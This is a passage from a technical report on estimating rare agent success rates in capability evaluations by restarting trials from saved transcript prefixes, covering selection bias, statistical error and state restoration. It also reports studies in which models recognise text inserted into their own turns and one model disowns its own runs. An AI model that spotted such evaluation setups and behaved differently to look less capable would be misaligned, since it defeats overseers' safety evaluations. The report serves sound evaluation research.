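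Agent transcripts easily reach this length. A prompt of 87,000 characters contains more than 20,000 tokens at four characters per token, so the source would need to write only one in twenty of them. Setlur and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training, where importance weights have high variance and limiting the largest ones introduces bias. Their method avoids the weights by using successful prefixes only as starting points. This works for training but would leave the selection bias uncorrected in an evaluation.

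Human prefixes have a further problem, since nobody knows how likely a person was to write each word. Phuong and colleagues tried to avoid exact weights for runs with human help. At each step, their agent proposes several continuations, ranked by their probability under the model, and an expert takes the first one that seems to make progress. If this is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

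Højmark and colleagues point out that this factor is at most one half, even when the expert takes the agent's first proposal. For an agent that almost always makes progress by itself, the correct factor is close to 1, but ten such steps would produce an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. In their tests, the estimates were too low on every task and correlated little with the real success rates. A run with expert help can still supply a starting state for a stage that the agent has never reached, but trials started there measure only the agent's success from that state.

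### Continuing another model's work

Since weights are impractical, it matters how much a borrowed prefix changes the result. Ganz and colleagues found large effects in coding. Opus 4.7 solved 79.2% of tasks by itself but only 69.2% when it continued from Haiku's full transcript and files. Haiku solved 54.6% by itself and 65.6% when it continued from Opus. These are success rates for whole tasks, and the runs had not necessarily passed any common milestone, so some of the effect reflects how good the earlier work was. Still, a new model tested from a weaker predecessor's prefixes may appear less capable than it is.

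The model that wrote the prefix can affect the result even when the tested model adds only one reply. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models write the last reply in conversations whose earlier replies came from another of the nine. On a test in which instructions accumulated over three turns, success changed by −8 to +13 percentage points. Of the 72 pairings, 18 showed a significant effect at the 95% level, compared with about four expected by chance. Earlier replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the success of GPT-5-nano by 13 points but that of GPT-5-mini by less than one point. The score depended partly on how well the earlier model had followed the instructions, which may explain some of the 13-point gain.

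Prefixes from a stronger model do not guarantee a more favourable start. Li and Goyal gave ten models the beginning of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems that they had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. Some models solved up to 47.3% of the coding problems, but most of the reasoning they received there already contained the answer. Evaluators who want an upper bound therefore cannot simply use prefixes from the best available model.

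The results are more encouraging for ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations and from its own. They compared both sets of replies with GPT-5.4's real behaviour after release, which let them separate the error caused by borrowed prefixes from the error caused by an imperfect test environment. With both sources of error, the worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

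OpenAI also reports in a blog post that prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, gave surprisingly accurate predictions of real failure rates. These tests involved one reply at a time, and users wrote part of every prefix, so the source of the prefixes may matter more for agents working alone. In a chained estimate, even an error of a factor of 2.5 would make the product wrong by a factor of 39 if the same error occurred at four stages.

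### Whether the model notices

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it did not write its earlier turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as for one kind of video game over another, into its side of a conversation. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the text, it identified 9–35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never flagged its own text.

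The model often returned to its usual preference without identifying the inserted text. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models noticed the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they departed from it. When the researchers simply asked models to continue other altered conversations, the models almost never commented on the alteration. So if an agent says nothing about a borrowed prefix, evaluators can't conclude that the prefix had no effect.

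Most of the detection results come from asking models directly. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the instructions to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct state a 50% probability that researchers wrote the start of its answer. Such tests measure what a model can detect when it has a reason to check for text it didn't write, and a stage trial would not normally give it that reason.

A replay of the agent's own run can also look to the agent like someone else's work. Wang and colleagues found that one evaluation program inserted hidden formatting tags when it reloaded saved messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as evidence of another author, and removing them substantially changed its answers. A model's own judgement is also not a reliable record of authorship, since Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful coding runs.

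### A bound on the selection error

The error in a stage rate is at most the total variation distance between the prefix pool and the entry distribution. This distance is half the sum, over all prefixes, of the absolute difference between their probabilities in the two distributions:

|measured rate − true rate| ≤ ½ × sum over h of |P_pool(h) − P(h | M1)|

Apart from sampling error, the inequality holds because q(h) always lies between 0 and 1. The error from the pool's mix of prefixes is largest if the agent always passes from prefixes that are too common in the pool and always fails from those that are too rare. If q(h) has a narrower range, evaluators can get a tighter bound by multiplying the distance by the difference between the highest and lowest values of q(h).

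In the example, tidy runs make up 20% of all arrivals but 71.4% of the runs that later passed. Multiplying this 51.4-point gap by the difference in pass rates, 0.5 − 0.05, gives 23.1 points, which is the gap between the correct rate of 14% and the measured rate of 37.1%.

The bound rarely helps with borrowed prefixes. If a model flags 35% of texts it didn't write and none of its own, the distance between the two distributions must be at least 0.35. With long transcripts, a good detector could probably identify the source of nearly every one. The distance would then be close to 1, and the bound would allow almost any error. The bound also doesn't cover trimmed transcripts, because trimming changes q(h).

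The distance is more useful when evaluators use the agent's own arrivals but exclude some of them, because it then equals the excluded share, e. If the remaining prefixes give a stage rate of r, the true rate lies between (1 − e)r, if the excluded runs would all have failed, and (1 − e)r + e, if they would all have passed.

### Typical or most favourable prefixes

Evaluators need typical prefixes in their natural proportions to estimate the success rate of a full run. The average over these prefixes, with an allowance for sampling error, can also support an upper bound for a single run. For a campaign with retries, the bound depends instead on the highest q(h) the agent might encounter, because Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require a cap that holds after every history.

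Runs that later succeeded are a good place to search for favourable prefixes, since their prefixes have above-average pass rates. Selecting runs this way would spoil an estimate, but a search calls for it. Evaluators can also use prefixes from other models, human solutions and runs with hints, because the aim is to find a state from which the agent does well, however that state was reached.

The highest measured pass rate will often be high partly by chance. Suppose evaluators run ten trials from each of 20 prefixes and the true pass rate is 10% from all of them. There is about a 77% chance that at least one prefix will have a measured rate of 30% or more. Evaluators should therefore run new trials from the prefix with the highest rate and report only the new results.

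Even then, the search shows only that the agent can do at least this well from some state. A high rate can refute a claim that the agent is incapable, but a low rate doesn't prove it, because the search may have missed a better prefix. An upper bound would still depend on applying the transport assumption to the best prefix found.

### The sampling record

Readers can judge a prefix pool only if evaluators publish how they built it. KC and Budathoki provide a good model: they report the difficulty levels of their tasks, the seed that fixed the random order, the rules for cutting runs, and the counts from the 75 original runs to the 2,172 takeovers. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn, which is also useful when a prefix contains hints or human edits. For the second stage of the server task, a record might look like this:

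| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source runs | 200 full runs by the tested agent, with no hints; model version, instructions and message limit attached |
| Cut rule | Immediately after the first command that shows a working login, as checked by a script |
| Reach counts | 200 runs started, 50 reached the login, 45 entered the pool |
| Exclusions | 5 runs whose rented server was no longer available |
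| Changes to prefixes | None; full transcript and remaining message budget restored |
| Sampling rule | Random draws from the 45 prefixes, with replacement |

For later stages, the record should give the number of trials started and passed at each stage, since those trials supply the next pool. The example excludes 5 of 50 arrivals, or 10%. If the remaining prefixes give a pass rate of 2%, the true rate could be from 1.8% to 11.8%, before accounting for sampling error.

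## How many prefixes, and how many trials from each

A small prefix pool can mislead evaluators even if it is sampled fairly. Suppose only five runs reach the first milestone of the tidy-and-messy task, and evaluators start 20 second-stage trials from each. One in five arrivals is tidy, so there is about a 33% chance that all five prefixes are messy. In that case, about 5% of the 100 trials would pass, although the true rate is 14%. Another 1,000 trials from the same five prefixes would still give about 5%.

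Trials from the same prefix share its advantages and faults, so if one passes, the others are more likely to pass too. The 100 trials are therefore not independent evidence about the stage.

### Two sources of error

Suppose evaluators draw m prefixes independently from the entry distribution and run k trials from each. The variance of the measured stage rate is

Var = B/m + W/(mk)

B is the between-prefix variance, which measures how much q(h), the chance of passing from prefix h, varies across the entry distribution. W is the within-prefix variance, the average of q(h) × (1 − q(h)), which comes from randomness in individual trials. Running more trials from the same prefixes reduces only the second term, while adding prefixes reduces both.

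For the tidy-and-messy stage,

- B = 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.05)² = 0.0324
- W = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.088

With ten prefixes and ten trials from each, the variance is 0.00324 + 0.00088, which gives a standard error of 0.064. Evaluators who treated all 100 trials as independent would calculate 0.035 and report a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 13.

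The intraclass correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), is the correlation between two trials from the same prefix, and here it is about 0.27. The design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with the same number of independent trials. With ten trials from each of ten prefixes, it is 3.4, so the 100 trials give about the same precision as 29 independent ones. With 20 trials from each of five prefixes, it is 6.1, and the 100 trials give about the same precision as 16 independent ones. With five prefixes, the standard error stays above 0.08 however many trials the evaluators run.

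*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same formula for benchmarks, with tasks in place of prefixes. In one simulation, 20 tasks had random success probabilities and each was attempted 20 times. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025, about a third of that. More attempts at the same tasks reduced the incorrect figure further, although they added no information about tasks outside the sample.

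In the extreme case, where every prefix either always passes or always fails, ρ is 1 and repeated trials from a prefix add nothing to the first. In the earlier task with a 1-in-400 success rate, about five of 100 full runs pass the first stage. If one in 20 such prefixes always passes the second stage and the others never do, the chained estimate has a 78% chance of being zero, the same as the estimate from 100 full runs. The proof by Højmark and colleagues that dividing a task never increases the variance does not cover this case. It assumes that all trials are independent, which is true of trials from a single prepared state but not of repeated trials from a small pool of prefixes.

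The replay algorithm draws prefixes with replacement, which raises the standard error for ten prefixes and 100 trials from 0.064 to 0.066. Evaluators can avoid the increase by giving every prefix the same number of trials.

### Measuring the differences between prefixes

Physicists who use forward flux sampling have the same problem, because two stored configurations at one interface can have different chances of reaching the next. *Forward Flux Sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events*, an analysis of the method's efficiency, calls the variance of these chances the landscape variance. This variance is the same quantity as B. Running more trials per configuration reduces the ordinary sampling error but not the contribution of the landscape variance, which shrinks only when more configurations are used.

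To measure it, researchers run k trials from each stored configuration and count the passes. If S² is the variance of these counts and p is the overall pass rate, then

B ≈ (S²/k − p(1 − p)) / (k − 1)

If all the prefixes were equally good, S² would be about k × p(1 − p). The formula converts any excess over that value into an estimate of B. It needs at least two trials per prefix, because the result of a single trial can't show whether the prefix was good or the trial was lucky.

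Suppose ten trials from each of ten prefixes give 5, 6, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1 passes. The overall pass rate is 14%. If the prefixes were equally good, these counts would have a variance of about 1.2, but their actual variance is 4.9. The estimate of B is therefore (0.493 − 0.120)/9, or about 0.041. Ten prefixes allow only a rough estimate. It can come out negative by chance even if the prefixes differ in quality.

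The efficiency analysis measured the landscape variance in a simulated particle that random forces occasionally push from one stable position to another. At the first of seven interfaces, the pass rate was 11.4% and the landscape variance was 0.0035, so ρ was only about 0.035. Variance this small had little effect on the results, though according to the analysis it may matter more in complex systems. An agent's transcript and environment can vary in far more ways than a particle's position in two dimensions, but the value of 0.27 comes from an invented example, so evaluators would have to measure ρ for their own task.

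### The best number of trials per prefix

New prefixes usually cost more than new trials. If a new prefix costs as much as c trials, m prefixes with k trials each cost m(c + k). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(B + W/k) × (c + k)

Increasing k lowers the first factor but raises the second. The product is smallest when

k = √(c × W/B)

If only one full run in 20 reached the milestone and both stages took equally long, producing a prefix would take about as much running time as 20 trials. For the tidy-and-messy stage, the best number of trials per prefix, k, would then be √(20 × 0.088/0.0324), or about 7. The table shows what evaluators could do with the running time needed for 1,000 trials.

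| Trials from each prefix | Prefixes within the budget | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 43 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 37 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.065 |

Any k from 3 to 20 trials per prefix gives a standard error within about 10% of the minimum, so a rough estimate of B from a small pilot is enough to choose k. The best k depends on the kind of task, and would be about 24 with the simulated particle's first-interface values and the same cost ratio. If every prefix always passed or always failed, one trial from each would be enough.

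The calculation applies to prefixes that evaluators have yet to collect. They already have some from the runs they made to measure the first stage, and they should use each of these once before using any twice. The formula slightly understates the value of new prefixes because it ignores that extra full runs also improve the estimate of the first stage's own rate.

### When every trial fails

The formula for B doesn't help when no trial passes. Every prefix then has the same count, so the estimated variance and standard error are both zero. As Milletarì and Kundu point out for single tasks, an estimated error of zero after a run of failures does not mean the true success probability is zero.

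If 100 trials all fail, we can exclude stage rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but only if the trials are independent. Suppose they come from five randomly drawn prefixes, and that a share f of all arrivals always pass the stage while the rest never do. All five prefixes then fail with probability (1 − f)^5, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 45%, so the stage rate could be as high as 45%.

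No other mix of prefixes allows a higher pass rate. For a given average pass rate, a record of only failures is most likely when the trials from each prefix either all pass or all fail, because a prefix with an intermediate chance of passing would probably have produced at least one pass in its 20 trials. In general, the bound for m prefixes is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), however many trials are run from each.

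| Prefixes | Trials from each | Highest stage rate consistent with 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3% |
| 50 | 2 | 6% |
| 20 | 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 20 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 95% |

The last row also applies to a single prepared start if evaluators treat that start as a random draw from the entry distribution. A hundred failures from one state show that the agent rarely passes from there, but any conclusion about other states requires the transport assumption.

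A tighter bound requires a reason to believe that no prefix is almost certain to pass. If evaluators could show that even the best prefixes pass only half the time, the bound for five prefixes would fall to about 23%, because 20 trials from a prefix that passes half the time would almost certainly include a pass.

Without such a reason, the second-stage trials may add little to the evidence from full runs. Suppose that in the 1-in-400 task, five of 100 runs reach the first milestone and all 100 second-stage trials from them fail. Even if the 5% is exact, the limit for the whole task is about 2.3% (5% times 45%). A hundred failed full runs alone would give a limit of 3%.

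### The "agent script" task

The calibration test by Højmark and colleagues includes an example of a small pool. It comes from "agent script", the one task where the chained estimate missed even under strict grading. GPT-3.5 had to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again according to the output. Seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone. The 100 second-stage trials were drawn at random from those seven prefixes, about 14 from each.

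Even a 99.99% interval around the chained estimate of 0.1% did not include the full-run rate of 1%.

The published figures imply that no second-stage trial passed. The method adds one to the number of passes and two to the number of trials, so seven passes in 100 first-stage trials and none in 100 second-stage trials give 8/102 × 1/102, or 0.08%, which rounds to 0.1%. One second-stage pass would have given 0.15%, which rounds to 0.2%. A human-written start gave 4.3% on this task, which corresponds to about 55 second-stage passes in 100 if the researchers ran the same number of trials and kept the first-stage result.

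Højmark and colleagues blame the prefixes. All seven first-stage solutions appeared to be of poor quality, and reusing them probably carried their faults into the second stage. But poor solutions belong in the pool if the agent usually produces them. They cause an error only if these seven were worse than the agent's usual solutions, which could easily happen by chance in such a small sample. Suppose one solution in seven is good enough to pass the second stage every time, and the rest never pass. The true full-run rate would then be 7% × 1/7, or 1%, and a pool of seven would contain no good solution about 34% of the time.

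The published interval treats the 100 second-stage trials as independent, so it ignores differences between prefixes. Seven prefixes that all fail are consistent with a second-stage rate of up to 35%. Even if the first-stage rate is exactly 7%, the full-run rate could be as high as 2.4%, so there is no real contradiction with 1%.

The full-run rate is uncertain. One success in 100 runs gives a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes both the replayed estimate of 0.1% and the prepared estimate of 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.1%, 100 runs would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. The experiment therefore cannot show whether replayed or prepared starts gave the more accurate estimate.

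More second-stage trials from the same seven prefixes would not have settled it either. At the same pass rate, another 600 first-stage attempts would have produced about 42 more prefixes. If one trial had been run from each of the 49 prefixes and all had failed, the highest plausible pass rate would have been about 6% for the second stage and about 0.4% for the full run.

### Later pools with few ancestors

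At later stages, evaluators can overestimate how much evidence they have if they judge it by the number of saved prefixes. Suppose the first pool has two tidy and eight messy prefixes, and evaluators run ten trials from each. On average, the two tidy prefixes together produce ten second-stage passes, and the eight messy ones together produce four. If evaluators draw 100 third-stage trials from these 14 survivors, about 37 will pass. This new pool is almost four times as large as the first, but about 36 of its 37 prefixes descend from the two tidy ones and so share one of two early histories.

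Ancestors also disappear when all prefixes are equally good. If every pool contains five prefixes, two members of the next pool have a 1/5 chance of coming from the same parent. After three more stages, two members have a 49% chance of sharing an ancestor in the first pool. The efficiency analysis of forward flux sampling compares this to genetic drift. If the collections contain only about as many points as there are interfaces, the successful paths can be expected to come from a few starting points.

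Shared ancestry does no harm if the agent's early history stops affecting its success. The efficiency analysis assumes that success at one interface has no effect on success at the next. Under that assumption, as the number of trials grows, the relative variance of the final estimate falls towards the first interface's landscape variance divided by the product of the number of starting points and the square of that interface's pass rate. Later interfaces do not contribute to this limit because many new configurations represent each of them.

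For the tidy-and-messy stage, with ten first prefixes, this would give a standard error equal to 41% of the true value. But a tidy run stays tidy, so the first pool also affects later stages. Lagnoux and Lezaud give a variance formula for this case, based on how much starting states differ in their chance of completing the whole task, not just the next stage. Over the two remaining stages, that chance is 0.5², or 25%, for a tidy prefix and 0.05², or 0.25%, for a messy one. The standard error is therefore at least 60% of the true value of 5.2%, however many trials evaluators run at the later stages. Evaluators who ran 100 trials at each of the two stages and treated them all as independent would calculate 28%.

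The error would also vary widely between pools. About 11% of pools with ten prefixes contain no tidy run and would give an estimate of about 0.25% instead of 5.2%. Evaluators could not fix such a pool at the third stage, so the early pool needs the most care. Physicists follow a similar rule. *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019), a review of the method, describes exhaustive sampling of the starting region as the first step.

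Another option is to prevent most successful paths from descending from a few early prefixes. Allen and colleagues compare variants of forward flux sampling, including one based on the Rosenbluth method, which builds one path at a time. Researchers run several trials from a starting point, continue from one randomly chosen success, and begin the next path from a new starting point. Successful paths then have separate ancestors, and weights correct for the choice of which success to continue. According to the efficiency analysis, this may be the best variant when a path's history matters. But each path has only one configuration at each interface, so the landscape variance of every stage contributes to the error, no matter how many trials researchers run.

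### Intervals from whole families

To calculate an honest interval, evaluators need to know which original run each later trial came from. Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, use this idea for a related method that repeatedly copies some simulated particles and drops others. They give each starting particle a number, called an Eve index, which all its descendants inherit. If there are N particles at every step, n rounds of copying, and fᵢ final descendants of starting particle i, the relative variance of the estimate is approximately

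[(1/N) × the sum of (fᵢ − 1)² − n] / N

The estimated variance is large when a few families contain most of the final particles. Subtracting n removes the differences in family size that random copying would produce by itself. Lee and Whiteley calculate this estimate from a single run of the method. Their proofs assume that every particle has some chance of continuing, but an agent that fails a milestone has none. Evaluators can therefore use the general idea more safely than the exact formula.

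A simple way to apply it is to resample whole families:

1. Number every full run, including those that failed the first stage. Give each later trial the number of the run it descends from.
2. Draw the same number of full runs from this list at random, with replacement. Each time a run comes up, include its whole family of trials.
3. Recalculate the stage rates from the selected families and multiply them.
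4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the products is an approximate 95% interval.

Suppose the ten prefixes with 5, 6, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1 passes came from 100 full runs, and the second stage completes the task. Then 10% of the runs reached the milestone and 14% of the trials from it passed, so the chained estimate is 10% × 14%, or 1.4%. With only two stages, evaluators can calculate the standard error without resampling. They score each full run by the share of its ten trials that passed, or zero if it never reached the milestone. The 100 scores average 1.4%, and dividing their standard deviation by √100 gives a standard error of 0.79 percentage points. Treating all the trials as independent would give 0.54.

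Resampling prefixes also shows how much the estimate depends on the two best ones. In about 13% of resamples, neither appears, and the estimate then averages only 0.3%. Resampling individual trials would hide this dependence, because nearly every resample would include some passes from both.

The method becomes unreliable when few families remain. *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (2017) describes how repeated copying eventually leaves every particle with the same ancestor, so there are no separate families to compare. *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) notes that variance estimates become erratic well before that point because they depend on only a few distinct values. If every trial at a stage fails, every resample gives an estimate of zero, so evaluators have to use the bound based on the number of prefixes instead.

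Evaluators could also repeat the whole procedure independently. For example, they could divide 1,000 full runs into ten campaigns of 100, give each campaign its own pools, and calculate a chained estimate from each. The average of the ten estimates is the final estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √10 is its standard error. This method needs no record of ancestry and makes no assumption about how trials within a campaign are related. The smaller pools will run out of prefixes more often, and evaluators must include the resulting zeros in the average.

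## Restoring a recorded state, and what it costs

Every calculation so far assumes that a restored agent is as likely to pass the next stage as it was in the original run. Whether this is true depends on how evaluators restore the prefix. They can save a snapshot of the machine at the milestone and start each trial from a copy, rerun the agent's recorded actions on a clean machine, or give the agent its old transcript and rebuild the environment to match it as closely as they can.

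| Part of the state | Snapshot of the machine | Recorded actions run again | Transcript over a rebuilt environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and installed software | Survive if the snapshot covers the whole disk | Usually return, but downloads may have changed | Only what the evaluators rebuild |
| Running programs | Survive only if the snapshot includes memory | Start again | Only what the evaluators start |
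| Network connections | Usually break, because the other end has closed them | Open again | None |
| Clock | Continues from the old time or jumps to the present | Shows the present | Shows the present |
| Outside services | Stay as they are now | Receive every request a second time | Stay as they are now |

The remaining budget and the model's reasoning lie outside the machine, so evaluators must record them separately whichever method they use. Some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so an agent that had access to its full reasoning in the original run may have less information after restoration. If the agent has a six-hour time limit and restoration makes the clock jump forward a week, its program may end the trial immediately.

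### Saving the machine

A disk snapshot is enough if nothing the agent started is still running. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down agents' machines between actions and rebuilds them later, and it sets out when this is safe. Each action must run as a new process and finish completely before the next one starts. No action may rely on a background program, an open connection, an interactive shell session or data in another program's memory. Anything that has to last must be in designated folders. If a task breaks these rules, the system keeps the machine running. The server task breaks them as soon as the agent starts a language model that must stay in memory to answer the test message.

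Restoring files without memory can leave a machine in a state that never existed. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that two popular coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, undo changes with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git restores the files but not the programs using them, so a program that is still running may have the contents of files that no longer exist in its memory. If evaluators restore only the memory, the program returns to its earlier state, but the files have changed since. DeltaBox therefore saves files and memory as a pair and restores the files before any program resumes.

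Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine cannot undo what the agent did on other systems. *ACRFence* (2026) adds that agents issue different requests after being restored, so the usual protection against duplicates fails. For example, a hosting company may ignore a second order with the same order number, but a restored agent may make up a new number and rent another server.

Trials that should be independent can also affect each other through outside services. If 20 trials start from one prefix and use the same hosting account, the last agent may find servers that the earlier ones rented. Evaluators can avoid this by giving each trial its own account, but each account must then match what the transcript shows. A simulated service is easier to copy, though it may behave differently from the real one.

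The system in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* saves and restores the software and the agent's context together. It also tracks the browser session, the budget for the current request and the result of each step. Its purpose is to collect successful examples for training, so a resumed attempt can be useful even if the restored state differs slightly from the original. In a stage trial, the same difference could change the measured success rate.

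### Running the recorded actions again

Re-execution needs no snapshot, so evaluators can use it on old runs where they saved only the transcript. They run the recorded actions again instead of asking the model to choose new ones, because it might choose differently even with the same settings. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that fixing the random seed does not guarantee that a remote model will repeat its output.

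A replayed command can produce a different result from the one recorded. Suppose the agent installed a package in March, and the same command installs a newer version in June. Evaluators can keep the old result in the transcript, but then the transcript describes software that the machine no longer has. If they insert the new result instead, the agent's next recorded action may make no sense, because the agent chose it in response to the old result.

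Re-execution also repeats the agent's mistakes outside the machine. In the server task, it would rent two more servers, whose addresses and passwords would differ from those in the transcript.

*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) combines two methods to restart coding agents in the middle of earlier attempts. The system first checks whether the agent's commands changed anything outside the code repository, for instance by installing a package. If not, it restores the repository from a record of the edits, which takes seconds. Otherwise, it reruns all the earlier actions. The check looks for patterns in the commands, so it could miss changes made by an unusual command.

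### When the transcript and the environment disagree

Mismatches are most likely when evaluators have only a transcript and must rebuild everything else. A mismatch can make the next stage harder. For example, if the rebuilt machine lacks a package that the agent installed in the transcript, an agent with 11 messages left may use three of them to find the fault and reinstall the package, leaving eight for a stage that the original agent could attempt with 11.

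Bang and colleagues saw agents act on states that no longer existed. One agent had to change the font in a document. It tried to return to an earlier state but restored it imperfectly, so a terminal window covered the document and the font menu was no longer visible. The agent still scrolled down to find Times New Roman, as if the menu were open. An evaluator who restores a state imperfectly could cause the same behaviour.

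A mismatch can also make the stage easier. For example, the transcript may show that the disk is nearly full, while the rebuilt machine has plenty of space. Evaluators who reconstruct a state from a transcript tend to reproduce the changes the agent meant to make, and may miss side effects that the transcript never mentions. The agent then continues from a messy history on a clean machine, which may never happen in its full runs.

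### How often replays reproduce the original

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed agents' runs to find the step at which failure became unavoidable. Before relying on this method, they replayed whole runs and checked whether the result reproduced the benchmark's own score. They used SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair code, and three customer-service domains of τ²-bench.

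| Benchmark | Runs replayed | Score reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 120 | 116 | 97% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 203 | 198 | 98% |

They judged 80% too low and reported no replay results for the airline domain. All four settings are favourable to replay. The customer-service agents change simulated databases, and the coding agents work in a container that the benchmark supplies, so neither depends on live websites or rented machines. A matching score is also weaker evidence than a matching state, because a missing log file that the agent would have read next may not affect the score.

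An 80% replay success rate would make a chained estimate far too low. Suppose evaluators replay prefixes for the last three stages of a four-stage task, one replay in five fails at each stage, and an agent can never pass from a failed replay. Each of the three measured pass rates would be 20% too low, and the chained estimate would be 0.8³, or 51%, of the correct value. This error is dangerous for an inability argument because it makes the agent look less capable than it is. Prefixes should fail less often than full runs because they are shorter. If every action is equally likely to break the replay, a prefix half as long as a full run would fail about 11% of the time instead of 20%.

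### Keeping only the runs that replay

Evaluators could discard every prefix that does not replay reliably. Bang and colleagues used such a filter because they needed a predictable environment to test whether agents could undo an error. They took successful runs, replayed each sequence of actions three times, and kept it only if all three replays completed the task. They also waited ten seconds after each action to let the screen settle. On average, across the models and the two benchmarks, 64.4% of the recorded trajectories passed.

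| Model | Kept on OSWorld | Kept on WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,921 of 2,733 (70%) | 779 of 919 (85%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,912 of 2,749 (70%) | 407 of 867 (47%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 574 of 790 (73%) | 153 of 211 (73%) |
| EvoCUA-32B | 924 of 1,259 (73%) | 201 of 280 (72%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 227 of 1,277 (18%) | – |

The losses differ greatly between models, so comparing models on the surviving runs could favour one whose difficult runs had dropped out. The mix of tasks also changed: tasks that involve several applications make up 24% of the original OSWorld tasks but only 3% of the final set for UI-TARS, while the share of Chrome tasks rose from 7% to 25%. The replay filter caused only part of this shift, because the set included only tasks that UI-TARS had completed, and later filters removed more runs.

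The filter removes runs whose outcome depends on timing or chance. If a sequence of actions works with probability r each time, it survives three replays with probability r³. Suppose half of the prefixes always replay correctly and the other half do so 50% of the time. Only one in eight of the second half survives, so that group's share of the pool falls from 50% to 11%. The removed runs could be ones in which the agent waited for a slow download or worked around an unreliable website, and their chance of passing the next stage may be unusual.

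The surviving prefixes are not all reliable either. A sequence that works 80% of the time still has a 51% chance of passing all three replays.

The earlier bound for excluded prefixes shows how much uncertainty the filter could add. If evaluators lose 35.6% of a pool and measure a pass rate of 14% on the rest, the true rate for the whole pool could be anywhere from 9% to 45%, even before sampling error.

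Evaluators would also need a different criterion from that of Bang and colleagues, who kept only replays that completed the task. That criterion would exclude most prefixes in a pool, because they come from runs that later failed. Every run in the pool did pass the milestone, so evaluators can check whether the replay passes it again. A snapshot avoids much of this problem because it copies the result of the agent's actions without having to reproduce their timing.

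### Why recorded responses are not enough

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a program that records all traffic between an agent and the outside world and then plays it back with no network access. In a test of his or her own tool, Mudasiru reports a fidelity of 1.0 in 250 replays across five workloads. A perfect result is much easier to achieve under these conditions because the recording supplies the responses of both the model and its tools, so neither can respond differently.

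*NovaFabric* (2026) draws the same distinction for its own replay system. It claims deterministic results only for replays in which stored responses replace the model's, not for live agent runs.

After the milestone, a stage trial needs new decisions from the model and real responses to them, but a recording contains no response to a command the agent never issued. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives an example in which an agent looks up the same two documents as in the recorded run, but in the opposite order. A tool that returns recorded responses in sequence will give it the wrong document each time. Matching each response to its request solves that problem, but evaluators still need a rule for requests that have no match. If the agent's actions change the environment, evaluators need a simulator or the environment itself.

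Recorded responses are still useful for rebuilding the prefix. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the stored model and tool results up to the restart point, restores the files from a saved version, and runs everything after that point live. The system does not resend the earlier requests, so in the server task it would not rent more servers.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses a similar method and checks that each request in the rebuilt prefix matches the recorded one. Its guarantee covers only the prefix and holds only if evaluators reset, isolate or restore any outside state that matters. Evaluators therefore still need a faithful copy of the environment at the milestone.

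### What the prefixes cost

Collecting prefixes can cost far more than restoring them. If 7% of runs reach a milestone, as in the "agent script" task, collecting 50 prefixes takes about 714 runs on average. A 95% chance of getting at least 50 requires about 900 runs. AISI paid $85 for one test of a Claude Opus model on a cyber range and $1.19 for one of DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 714 runs would cost about $61,000 with the Claude model and about $850 with DeepSeek.

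These estimates are high, because evaluators can stop each run as soon as it passes the milestone or fails. The same runs also measure the first stage's success rate, with a standard error of about one percentage point. With full runs alone, evaluators would need about 1,429 runs to see 100 attempts at the second stage, compared with 714 runs and 100 restored trials here. However, trials that share a prefix provide less information than independent ones.

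Restoration takes little time. On a coding workload, Dong and colleagues measured about 0.4 seconds to restore a snapshot with the existing system E2B and 0.6 seconds with CubeSandbox, another existing system. DeltaBox took about 0.002 seconds by copying only what had changed. Copying the files and rerunning the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, about half of it for the actions. At that rate, restoring 100 trials would take only 24 minutes. But rerunning the actions takes longer as the prefix grows, and a prefix that includes hours of compiling or testing could take hours to rerun.

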